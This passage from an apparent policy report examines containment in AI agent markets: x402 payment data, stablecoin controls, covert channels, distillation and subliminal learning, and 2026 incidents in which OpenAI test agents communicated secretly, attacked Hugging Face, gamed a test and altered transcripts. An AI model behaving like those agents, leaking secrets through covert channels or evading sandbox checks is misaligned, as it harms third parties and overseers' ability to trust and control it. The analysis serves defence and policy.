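Anchorage Digital's $73 million figure comes from Harvey, so it isn't a separate estimate. The table's averages are total value divided by the number of payments. They contradict Anchorage Digital, which gives an average of 31 cents, and Visa, which describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent.

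The disagreement arises partly because nothing on a blockchain labels a payment as x402, so researchers must decide what to count. Ling and colleagues began with all USDC transfers on Base that used a signed authorization, worth $772 million, and kept those that a known settlement service had submitted, worth $44.1 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted such a payment would have given a total of $42 billion.

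Artificial trades account for much of the rest. Some websites rank services by their number of payments, so an operator can climb the ranking by paying itself. This costs almost nothing because the settlement service usually covers the blockchain fee. In one case, a funder sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which received $415,765 and sent $408,848 back to the funder.

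Ling and colleagues sorted payments by what they could prove from the record. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money stayed in a completely closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets in a linked group, and could come from an operator inflating its numbers or a legitimate platform moving money among its customers' agents. Only 15% went to someone outside any known group.

Genuine trade on Base was therefore worth at most $20.3 million, the amount that Ling and colleagues could not prove artificial. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an unlinked payer to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, since many honest sellers may not be in the catalogue.

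CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* explains that Artemis's filter screens for wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or cycle money between addresses. The filter probably misses many payments within linked groups, because Visa's adjusted count of 109.6 million is more than five times the 20.5 million payments that Ling and colleagues traced to outsiders on Base. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a higher adjusted total and attributes about 90% of the spending to roughly 4,000 wallets.

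The x402.org figures may be old. A 30-day total of $24.2 million that circulated in May 2026 is almost identical to the one Bloomberg used in March. Vaughn, in the news site Forkast, cites a 30-day count of 75.41 million payments. That count would fit November 2025, when Base alone carried 64.3 million payments, but Base carried only 25.3 million from January to late June 2026.

Even without artificial trades, payment data doesn't show how much of the spending came from agents, because ordinary scripts can use x402 too. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He estimates that agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. He assumes that agents pay varying prices, so his test would miss one that buys the same service every day.

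Most of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Harvey wrote his report for the trading firm Keyrock in collaboration with Coinbase and two other companies that build agent payment systems. Visa wants to process agents' payments, and TRM Labs sells the kind of monitoring that Hodge recommends. But all the estimates from analysts who tried to remove artificial trades suggest that the market is far too small to test how exit controls would work under pressure.

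### One token, one blockchain, one company

The claim that x402 relies on one token is well supported. Hodge found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value, and Harvey found that it made up 98.6% of payments.

The claims about one blockchain and one company need more qualification. Ling and colleagues counted payments on two large blockchains, Base and Solana, but not on a third, Polygon. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Base carried at least 73% of the payments they counted. In August 2026, according to the data company Bitquery, Base carried 53.1% of all USDC payments with signed authorizations and Polygon carried 44.5%. Bitquery's figures include many payments that don't use x402, but they suggest that Base's lead may not last.

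Coinbase's settlement service dominates on Base and barely matters on Solana.

| | Base | Solana | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 136.7 million | 49.5 million | 186.2 million |
| Coinbase's share of payments | 63.5% | 1.7% | 47% |
| Coinbase's share of value | 63.2% | 3.2% | 53% |

Across the two blockchains, Coinbase handled slightly less than half of the payments and slightly more than half of their value. These shares include artificial trades, so Coinbase's share of genuine trade could be quite different.

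Concentration helps containment only if leaving is difficult. Ling and colleagues list 30 settlement services on Base, and a seller can switch between them by changing a setting. Switching tokens is harder because buyers and sellers must both accept the new one, but several other dollar stablecoins already exist. Concentration also means that if Circle froze the wrong addresses, or people lost confidence in its reserves as they briefly did in 2023, almost every x402 seller would have a problem at once.

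### Who can stop a payment

Circle has the most direct control because it can block an address from sending or receiving USDC, whichever settlement service the seller uses. In August 2022, after the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' tokens to hide where they came from, Circle froze the USDC at its addresses. But Circle first has to know which address to block. A fraudster can create thousands of addresses, or swap his USDC for a token that nobody can freeze before Circle receives the order to block him. Blocking an address that a platform uses for many customers would also freeze honest customers' money.

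Although a settlement service never holds the money or the wallet's keys, as the crypto firm Galaxy points out, it can refuse to submit a payment, limit how many it accepts from one owner or charge a fee. On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began charging for each settlement, and x402 payments on Base had their largest sustained fall. Some operators were shutting down their artificial trading around then, so Ling and colleagues can't say how much of the fall the fee caused. Even if the fee caused all of it, stopping a profitable fraud would be much harder than driving away customers who sent payments to themselves because settlement was free.

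An exchange can refuse to convert tokens to bank money, and it usually knows its customer's name. But the balance it sees may have come from thousands of tiny sales. At Jin and colleagues' average of 5.5 cents per payment, a seller would need about 18,000 payments to receive $1,000. Hodge warns that controls designed for people miss such payments because they are too small and too numerous.

Coinbase operates an exchange, a settlement service and the Base blockchain, so it could connect more of this information than most companies. If a user bought USDC on its exchange and sent it to an agent's wallet, Coinbase could link that wallet's payments to her name. She could break this link by first moving the tokens through another exchange, though that exchange would then know who she was.

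### Who counts as the customer

An agent can't be a bank's customer because it has no legal identity for the bank to check. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that the legal principal remains a person or institution even when software makes the payment. In practice, the duty to identify that principal depends on who holds the key to the wallet.

A company that holds a user's tokens normally has to check her identity because she is its customer. If she or her agent holds the key to the tokens instead, there may be no financial firm involved. Anchorage Digital points out that companies that only supply wallet software fall outside anti-money-laundering monitoring because they never hold the funds. The international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) similarly apply to businesses that exchange, hold or transfer crypto-assets for others, but not to people who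 pay each other directly from their own wallets.

The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, will subject stablecoin issuers to the main US anti-money-laundering law when it takes effect, by January 2027 at the latest. Issuers will have to identify their customers, report suspicious activity and be able to freeze tokens when the law requires it. The Treasury bureau FinCEN proposed a rule on these controls in April 2026. The rule isn't binding until FinCEN makes it final, although Anchorage Digital writes that it already requires the controls. The identity checks will also cover few owners of AI agents, since most people buy USDC from an exchange and never deal with its issuer, Circle.

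The European Union's crypto-asset regulation, known as MiCA, requires firms to have a licence to exchange, hold or transfer crypto-assets for clients. A companion law makes these firms send the payer's and recipient's details with every transfer, however small. For transfers above €1,000 to or from a customer's own wallet, they must also check that the customer controls the wallet. Payments between two private wallets are exempt if no such firm takes part.

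It is unclear whether a settlement service counts as such a firm. MiCA's definition of a transfer service doesn't mention holding the client's money, so a settlement service might need a licence in the EU. In the United States, a firm generally counts as a money transmitter if it accepts money from one person and passes it to another, so a service that only submits signed authorizations has a good argument that it is exempt. If the EU and the United States did treat these services differently, sellers could switch to an American one just by changing a web address.

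An exchange has the same duties whether a person or a program starts the transaction, even though, as Harvey complains, neither law explicitly addresses payments between machines. The gap is in payments that involve no exchange or other regulated firm.

Legislators have gone further on liability than on identity. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously. The law removes only that defence, so an injured person still has to find the company and prove the rest of the case. Anchorage Digital reads the law too broadly, as making all of these companies responsible for whatever the agent does.

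According to Anchorage Digital, the IMF has called for regulators to move from "know your customer" to "know your agent". In January 2026 the World Economic Forum described this as establishing an agent's identity, linking it to a responsible person or organisation, confirming what it may do and monitoring it. The link to a responsible person matters most for containment, and it is largely missing. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities in a public registry of agents, but Hodge notes that owners register voluntarily and nobody verifies their claims. Banks could make such a registry more useful by confirming the owner's name when an agent registers, much as brokers can supply the names behind the anonymous customer numbers in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

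### How long money can stay inside

Checks at exit points work best if money leaves soon after someone earns it. So far there is little sign of agents earning money and spending it with one another. Ling and colleagues found very few pairs of wallets that paid each other in both directions, and few payments that passed along a chain. Most of the money that circulated did so within operators' own loops. A company like Firecrawl has to convert much of what it earns into ordinary money, because its staff and suppliers mostly want to be paid that way.

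This could change if agents had more to buy from one another. Suppose that after each payment there is a chance e that the recipient converts the money. On average, a dollar then makes

1 / e

payments before it leaves. If e is 50%, an exchange sees the recipient of every second payment. If e falls to 1%, a dollar makes 100 payments, and the exchange sees only the last recipient. At one payment a day, that would take more than three months, and a fraud at the start could be long over. The blockchain would still show the 100 payments, but not who made them.

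Some newer systems would show even less. The Machine Payments Protocol, by Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, lets an agent deposit money once and then pay with signed vouchers that aren't recorded on the blockchain. Mao and colleagues consider it the most operationally mature of the protocols they compared, though Visa puts payments in its first few weeks at only about $25,000. The public record may show just the deposit and the final balance, so an investigator would have to ask the seller for records of the individual payments.

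Money can also leave without passing through an exchange. If a landlord accepts USDC as rent, the tenant gets somewhere to live without a bank or exchange checking where the money came from. A government could require landlords to check, as some already must for large cash payments, but requiring the same of cafés would be impractical. An agent seeking data or software doesn't need an exchange either.

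People who can't pass an identity check can pay someone else to convert their tokens. If the conversion costs 10% of the amount, it adds 10% to the running cost c in the threshold model, so a company trying to avoid a rule that costs 2% would lose money. A thief would still keep 90% of what he stole. Exit checks are therefore better at keeping ordinary businesses inside the rules than at stopping theft.

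Exits are still the best place to begin, because the firms there must already identify their customers and regulators can punish them for failing. Stopping theft depends more on acting quickly than on checking identities. A settlement service could hold unusually large payments for an hour before submitting them, giving the owner time to object and Circle time to block the address. A one-cent purchase could go through immediately, since the owner has little to lose. The delay would work only if other settlement services imposed it too, or if the owner's wallet refused to sign large payments without it.

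## Value that leaves as information, code or capability

If someone moves $1 million in USDC out of an agent market, her balance inside falls by $1 million and the same amount appears at another address, where Circle may still be able to freeze it. If her agent sends out a battery design instead, the market still has the design. No balance changes, so an auditor who adds up the accounts finds nothing missing. The recipient can make more copies at almost no cost, and nobody can retrieve them.

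None of the six claimed differences between agents and financial firms mentions copying, yet it may matter more than any of them. A check that stops 99% of stolen money leaves the thieves with 1%. A check that stops 99 out of 100 copies of a design has failed, because one copy is enough. If each attempt to send the design out has a chance q of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

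1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1% and 100 attempts, that is 63%.

Some information loses its value quickly. A leaked bid, for example, is worthless once the auction ends. Copying designs, programs and skills that stay useful for years does more lasting damage.

### Why a limit on data doesn't limit value

An operator can protect large files by limiting how much data leaves a sandbox. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying out Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of parameters would take nearly eight years. But the secret key to a bitcoin or USDC wallet is only 32 bytes long, however much the wallet holds, and would fit in the comment field of a hotel booking.

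Secrets of this size already leak in ordinary use, and they can leak through the requests sent to a model as well as through its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an engineer who was using what seemed to be Moonshot's Kimi model to build a system for a large Chinese state-owned company. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude. The engineer's requests contained working login credentials for several major Chinese companies.

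An owner who notices a leaked key in time can move her money to a new wallet, and a wallet that requires two keys is safe if only one leaks, but designs have no equivalent protection. A valuable secret can also be shorter than a key. A single word about whether a drug trial succeeded could be worth millions to a share trader.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on her data without the program passing that data to anyone else. The program might save a copy for its owner to collect later, or hide information in the bill it sends for its services. It might also signal to another program on the same machine by varying how heavily it uses the computer, which changes how fast the other program runs. Lampson called this last route a covert channel because nobody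 designed it for communication.

Confinement is simple if a program may not call any other program, but few useful programs can work that way. For other programs, Lampson wanted the customer to decide what goes into each channel, for instance by making the program run at a fixed pace. That slows the program down, and some leakage usually remains. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers accepted covert channels slower than one bit per second in most settings. At one bit per second, Kimi K3's parameters would take about 700,000 years to leak, but a 32-byte key would take just over four minutes.

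Leakage is harder to prevent in a sandbox economy than in Lampson's case, where the customer was allowed to see everything the program produced. A sandbox's customers are often outside it, so the product has to cross the boundary. For example, an agent that designs a molecule for a drug company must send the company the molecule. Tomašev and colleagues had this leakage problem in mind when they warned of capability exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of an ability.

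The problem is milder for services with short answers. An agent that picks one of 1,000 hotels sends out at most about 10 bits of information per booking, whereas an agent that writes software might send out millions. But the hotel agent could still pass on a 256-bit key in 26 bookings if someone outside knew how to read its choices. Short answers limit accidental leaks much more than deliberate ones.

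### Selling something the buyer can copy

Information is awkward to trade because, as Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), a buyer can't judge what it is worth until he has it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, a robot pays an online agent for a summary of where other robots are, so that it can judge whether the price offered for a job is fair. They suggest that a blockchain could let the seller prove how much information it has gathered. That wouldn't show whether the information is any good.

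Agents may be able to solve part of Arrow's problem because, unlike people, they can be made to forget. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a buyer's agent should read the information inside the market, decide whether to buy it, and forget it if it doesn't. This works only if the agent can't send out what it has read, which gives sellers a reason to prefer a sandbox. In the threshold model, this adds to b, the benefit of staying inside.

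Forgetting doesn't help after the information is sold. Arrow pointed out that a single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information cheaply. He also doubted that the law could fully prevent this, because using information productively tends to reveal some of it.

### Learning a model's skills from its answers

A company that sells a model's answers may gradually give away the model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading developers forbid outsiders from distilling them, as Liu (2026) explains in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*.

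In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers.

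| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

A daily limit per account would have made Alibaba's campaign harder but might not have stopped it. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to maintain that volume, and in February Anthropic had already described one reseller's network with more than 20,000.

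Harvested answers can also be sold. Anthropic claims that some resellers of access to Claude saved their customers' conversations and sold them, and that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought. It also claims that MiniMax used a shell company, as the owner of an offshore account might, to set up its own reseller. Banning an account stops new exchanges but doesn't affect transcripts that others already hold.

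Protecting one model more strictly seems to have moved some harvesting to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model, which they thought were less well protected. This looks like Goodhart's boundary problem, with models in place of jurisdictions, though it is one company's account of one case.

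### How far to trust the distillation claims

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports US limits on selling them chips. It identified who ran the February campaigns partly from network addresses and data attached to the requests, which outsiders can't check. On 8 September 2026 the US cyber defence agency made similar accusations against six developers, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Anthropic accused five of the six that week or earlier, and the agency may have relied partly on the same evidence.

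The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* found no public response from the three developers named in February. Alibaba had not answered Chen and Zhang's questions when their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), appeared in June, and Moonshot declined to comment in September. China's commerce ministry gave a fuller reply, reported in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry calls the accusations groundless in fact and law, but also defends distillation as normal and points out that US companies have reported distilling Chinese models. It is therefore unclear which of the alleged acts the ministry denies.

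The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a copying model gained from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a developer without a good training process for some skill can improve a lot from a small amount of data, but that most distillation is a fairly harmless way of cleaning up data the developer already has. In July a White House official claimed that Moonshot had used Fable to help develop Kimi K3. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source, because the two launches were so close together. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot forwarded requests mostly to Opus models.

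The evidence shows that a model's ordinary answers can carry valuable skills, since developers rely on this when they distil their own models. There is much weaker evidence about how far the Chinese developers would have fallen behind without Claude.

A filter on dangerous subjects may not be enough to contain such skills. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the harvested exchanges contain little about either. General reasoning ability carries over from one subject to another. An operator that removed every answer about viruses from a sandbox's output might still let out much of the ability to work on them.

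Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the real reduction may be smaller. Even a 99% reduction would leave about 1.5 million exchanges from a campaign the size of Alibaba's, ten times the number the February account attributes to DeepSeek.

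The new methods also make the product less useful to honest customers. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less valuable but gives investigators less to read when an agent has caused harm. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that some developers will have to change their software because they can no longer edit earlier parts of certain conversations.

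### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Anthropic's classifiers screen for suspicious patterns of requests, and a human reviewer at a sandbox's exit would look for suspicious content. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), an experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues, suggests that both would miss some of what a model passes on. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't just numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

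Harmful traits passed in the same way. When the first model had learned to give malicious answers, a model trained on its numbers gave them to nearly 10% of neutral questions, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on numbers from a normal model did so less than 1% of the time. An ability also passed between small image-recognition networks in a toy test, where the second network identified more than half of a set of handwritten digits without having trained on a picture of one.

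Transfer largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues proved that if both models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second away from the first, whatever the outputs are about. This explains why the content of the data matters so little. The danger is limited, however, because the outsider needs a model from the same family.

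Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues reproduced the effect later in 2025, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, and found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. The effect depended on a few words or numbers after which models with different preferences would have written something different next.

The experiments show that outputs can carry something else out of a sandbox even when every output is inspected. They don't show an agent sending anything on purpose, and nothing passes unless somebody trains a model on the outputs. But if a few operators supply most models, as many expect, agents inside and outside a sandbox will often belong to the same model family. An operator could reduce the risk by having a model from a different family rewrite text before it leaves. This is practical for a report but could break a program.

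### What finance and law do about secrets

Banks and governments have tried to contain valuable knowledge before, with rules that act at different points.

| Precedent | What it restricts | Possible counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier inside a bank | Which departments may know a secret | Keeping one client's data from agents that serve another |
| Insider-trading law | Trading on a secret | Fining an owner whose agent trades on leaked data |
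| Trade-secret law | Taking, revealing or using a secret improperly | Ordering a company to stop using a copied design |
| Export control | Sending technical knowledge abroad | Requiring a licence for outputs on dangerous subjects |

A bank that advises on a takeover often trades the target's shares, so it must keep what its advisers know from its traders. US brokers began to build barriers between the two groups after 1968, when the SEC penalised Merrill Lynch. The firm had learned of Douglas Aircraft's falling profits while preparing to sell the company's bonds, and had warned some large investors. Barriers still fail when a firm profits from crossing them. In 2024 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay about $249 million over leaks of clients' plans to sell large blocks of shares, and the SEC found that the bank had not enforced its barriers.

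Restricting access to information works better for agents than for bankers. A banker who changes departments still remembers what she learned in the old one, but an operator can start each agent with an empty memory. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking an agent's registered role to the databases it may search, since an agent can't leak information it never received. Restricting access does less to contain skills, because every copy of a model has them from the start.

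Insider-trading law mostly punishes people for trading on what they know rather than trying to stop them from knowing it. This is practical because a trade leaves a record with a date, price and account. Even so, the finance researchers Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš have estimated that illegal trading precedes about one in five takeovers. Liability for use could work similarly for agents that trade on leaked bids or prices in a logged market, but it would work badly for a stolen program that someone runs on a private server, because that leaves no public record.

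Trade-secret law can also stop a company from using what it took. In 2017 the self-driving car company Waymo sued Uber, claiming that a former Waymo engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before joining Uber. Waymo still had its files, so there was nothing to give back. Under the 2018 settlement, Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. That remedy required a defendant with money, products that experts could inspect and a court with power over both companies.

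The law allows people to discover a secret independently or take apart a product they bought. Distillation is a hard case because the customer pays for the answers but may have used a false identity and broken the seller's terms to get them. The Chinese ministry accuses US companies of imposing unfair terms.

### When export controls on knowledge worked

Governments have had little success keeping software inside a border. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and investigated him for three years, but brought no charges. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which anyone could take abroad and scan. In 2000 the government dropped most of its export restrictions on encryption.

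Controls worked better where knowledge was useless without scarce equipment. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took Dutch designs for uranium centrifuges to Pakistan, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nobody could take the designs back, but centrifuges also need special metals and precise parts, and in 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipload of parts on its way to Libya. The controls on equipment delayed these programmes, though they didn't prevent Pakistan or North Korea from building a bomb.

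Distilled skills fall between PGP and centrifuges in how easily they spread. Training a large model on stolen answers takes many advanced chips, so Anthropic argues that limits on chip sales also limit the scale of distillation. The argument is sound for developers who want to match the best models, but weaker for a small model that only has to do one harmful thing well. Once someone publishes a model's weights, the model spreads much as PGP did.

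### Punishing use or stopping the output

For most commercial information, punishing improper use works better than inspecting everything that leaves, because it lets honest trade continue and puts the burden on people who misuse what they get. But the law must be able to reach the defendant, and politics can protect a defendant even then. In a letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic suggested penalties for Chinese developers, noting that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that direct action against companies could deter them more than other measures. It reports that the US government was preparing in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but then held back, and it describes the wider trade relationship as the main obstacle.

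Punishment also comes after the harm. If a furniture design leaks, a court can estimate the owner's lost sales and award damages, but damages can't undo the release of a working method for making a pathogen. Outputs like that need to be checked before they leave the sandbox, even if the checks also delay some harmless research.

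## Private operators and public regulators as enforcers

Either the operator or a public regulator could check dangerous outputs before they leave a sandbox. An operator can suspend an account, change its software or cut off a customer without anyone's permission. A regulator usually has to gather evidence and hear the company's side first, but it can demand records, impose fines and hold every competitor to the same rule. Finance divides enforcement between the two, and some private bodies have policed financial markets for decades.

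### How private bodies police markets

After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' pre-crash prices. They did not need court approval, just as Blizzard does not need it to cancel trades in *World of Warcraft*.

FINRA, a private body, writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Nearly every US broker that deals with the public has to join, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business. But FINRA can demand documents only from its members and the people who work for them. Similarly, an AI operator can search its own logs but can't make a competitor open its logs. Private bodies can, however, respond quickly to new technology. Guda and colleagues list guidance on agents that FINRA issued for 2026, when US bank regulators left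 agentic AI out of their own guidance.

Card networks control merchants through the merchants' banks. Visa and Mastercard track how many payments customers dispute, and they charge the bank if a merchant has too many disputes. A bank that drops a merchant for serious violations must add it to a list that Mastercard keeps for five years, and other banks check the list before they accept a new merchant. Agent platforms could share a similar list of agent owners, which would make it harder for someone expelled from one platform to start again on another. However, a wrongly listed merchant depends on the bank that listed it to correct the mistake.

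The networks can also act much faster than a legislature. In December 2020, a New York Times column described illegal videos on Pornhub. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site, which then removed most of its videos.

A company that runs an app store can use the same power to protect its income. Apple removes apps that steal data, but in August 2020 it also removed the game *Fortnite* hours after its maker, Epic Games, added a payment option that avoided Apple's 30% commission. *Fortnite* returned to the US store in May 2025, after years in court.

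### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool. SpaceX had just bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia report, and OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI gives distrust as its reason, writing that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, violated OpenAI's terms of service.

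SpaceX also competes with OpenAI. It wanted Cursor partly as a coding agent to rival OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026). IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthens Codex. Both motives may be real, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. OpenAI did not have to show that anyone had misused its models through Cursor.

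The cut-off was slower and less complete than an operator's powers might suggest. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract allowed, and proposed to end access on 12 November, but refused to supply new models in the meantime. IDC notes that developers with their own OpenAI accounts can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor. An operator trying to exclude a dangerous customer would have to close that route too.

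An operator's interests are a poor guide to whom it should exclude, because it can profit from customers who harm others. Suppose a marketplace earns $2 million a year from a customer whose agents do $10 million of damage to other people. If the marketplace bears 5% of the damage, it loses $500,000 and still gains $1.5 million by keeping the customer. A 20% chance of a $10 million fine adds an expected cost of $2 million, which makes the marketplace better off without the customer.

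Suppose another customer also brings in $2 million and does no damage, but competes with the marketplace. If dropping this customer would win back $3 million of business, the marketplace would gain $1 million. Without supervision, operators are likely to keep some harmful customers who pay well and exclude some harmless ones who compete with them.

A fine can correct a marketplace's failure to police its sellers. In July 2026 the European Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for doing too little to stop illegal sales, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). But a fine does not stop a marketplace from unfairly excluding competitors, and could make this worse by giving the marketplace a respectable reason to do it.

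### What happened in 2026, and who noticed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and from 8 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

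These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had an impossible test task and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

| Company | What its models did | Who discovered it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
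| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face, which stopped the attack. OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July |
| OpenAI | Entered four accounts at four other services during the same incident | OpenAI, in its review after the break-in | 28 July |
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations during tests, in cases going back to April | Anthropic, in a review of more than 140,000 test runs | 30 July |

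On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also named Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as having had incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The agents had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. Meta's incident was already public in August, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) mentioned it alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

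OpenAI's delay is the clearest evidence against relying on operators alone. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI started investigating on 19 July, 11 days after the agents began exchanging messages. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI had been a victim too. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it.

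OpenAI had the records, since METR later read more than 1,000 of them, but no one was alerted in time. Agents had also tried to falsify their own records. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. An operator that investigates its own agents therefore needs a second record that the agents can't change.

Anthropic found its cases itself, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* suggests that it looked only because of OpenAI's incident. The earliest had gone unreported for about three months. There may be other cases that nobody has looked for. In November Virkkunen told journalists that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

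These incidents are weak evidence about how often agents would escape from a market. OpenAI had told its models to hack and had removed protections that its customers' agents normally work under. A shopping agent isn't told to hack and usually has less computing power to spend on one task. The incidents are stronger evidence about detection. Misbehaving agents might be easier to detect in a market than in a test environment, because people who lose money complain, or harder, because millions of ordinary trades would obscure a few hundred misbehaving agents.

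### What the companies did next

The companies also took steps that cost them money and embarrassed them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, an EU official said in a Reuters report carried by Euronext. OpenAI named its own models as the attackers and put them under stricter controls, which it admitted would slow its research. OpenAI (2026) says it also shut down and encrypted the most capable model involved, a research prototype it had never planned to release.

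OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around a limit on internet access. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests. A regulator might have needed months to order any of this, but OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause should end.

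OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and the terms show how much an outside investigator depends on the operator. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, as OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The three had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

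OpenAI chose the period and questions that METR could examine. The earlier incidents in training, the damage to OpenAI's own systems and its plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. METR acknowledges that some decisions about wording were affected by its concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

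The investigation was still useful for prevention. OpenAI first reported in July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training taught the agents to misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A company that fears the result can decline to be investigated, so a public authority would need the power to require it.

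### Public powers at the end of 2026

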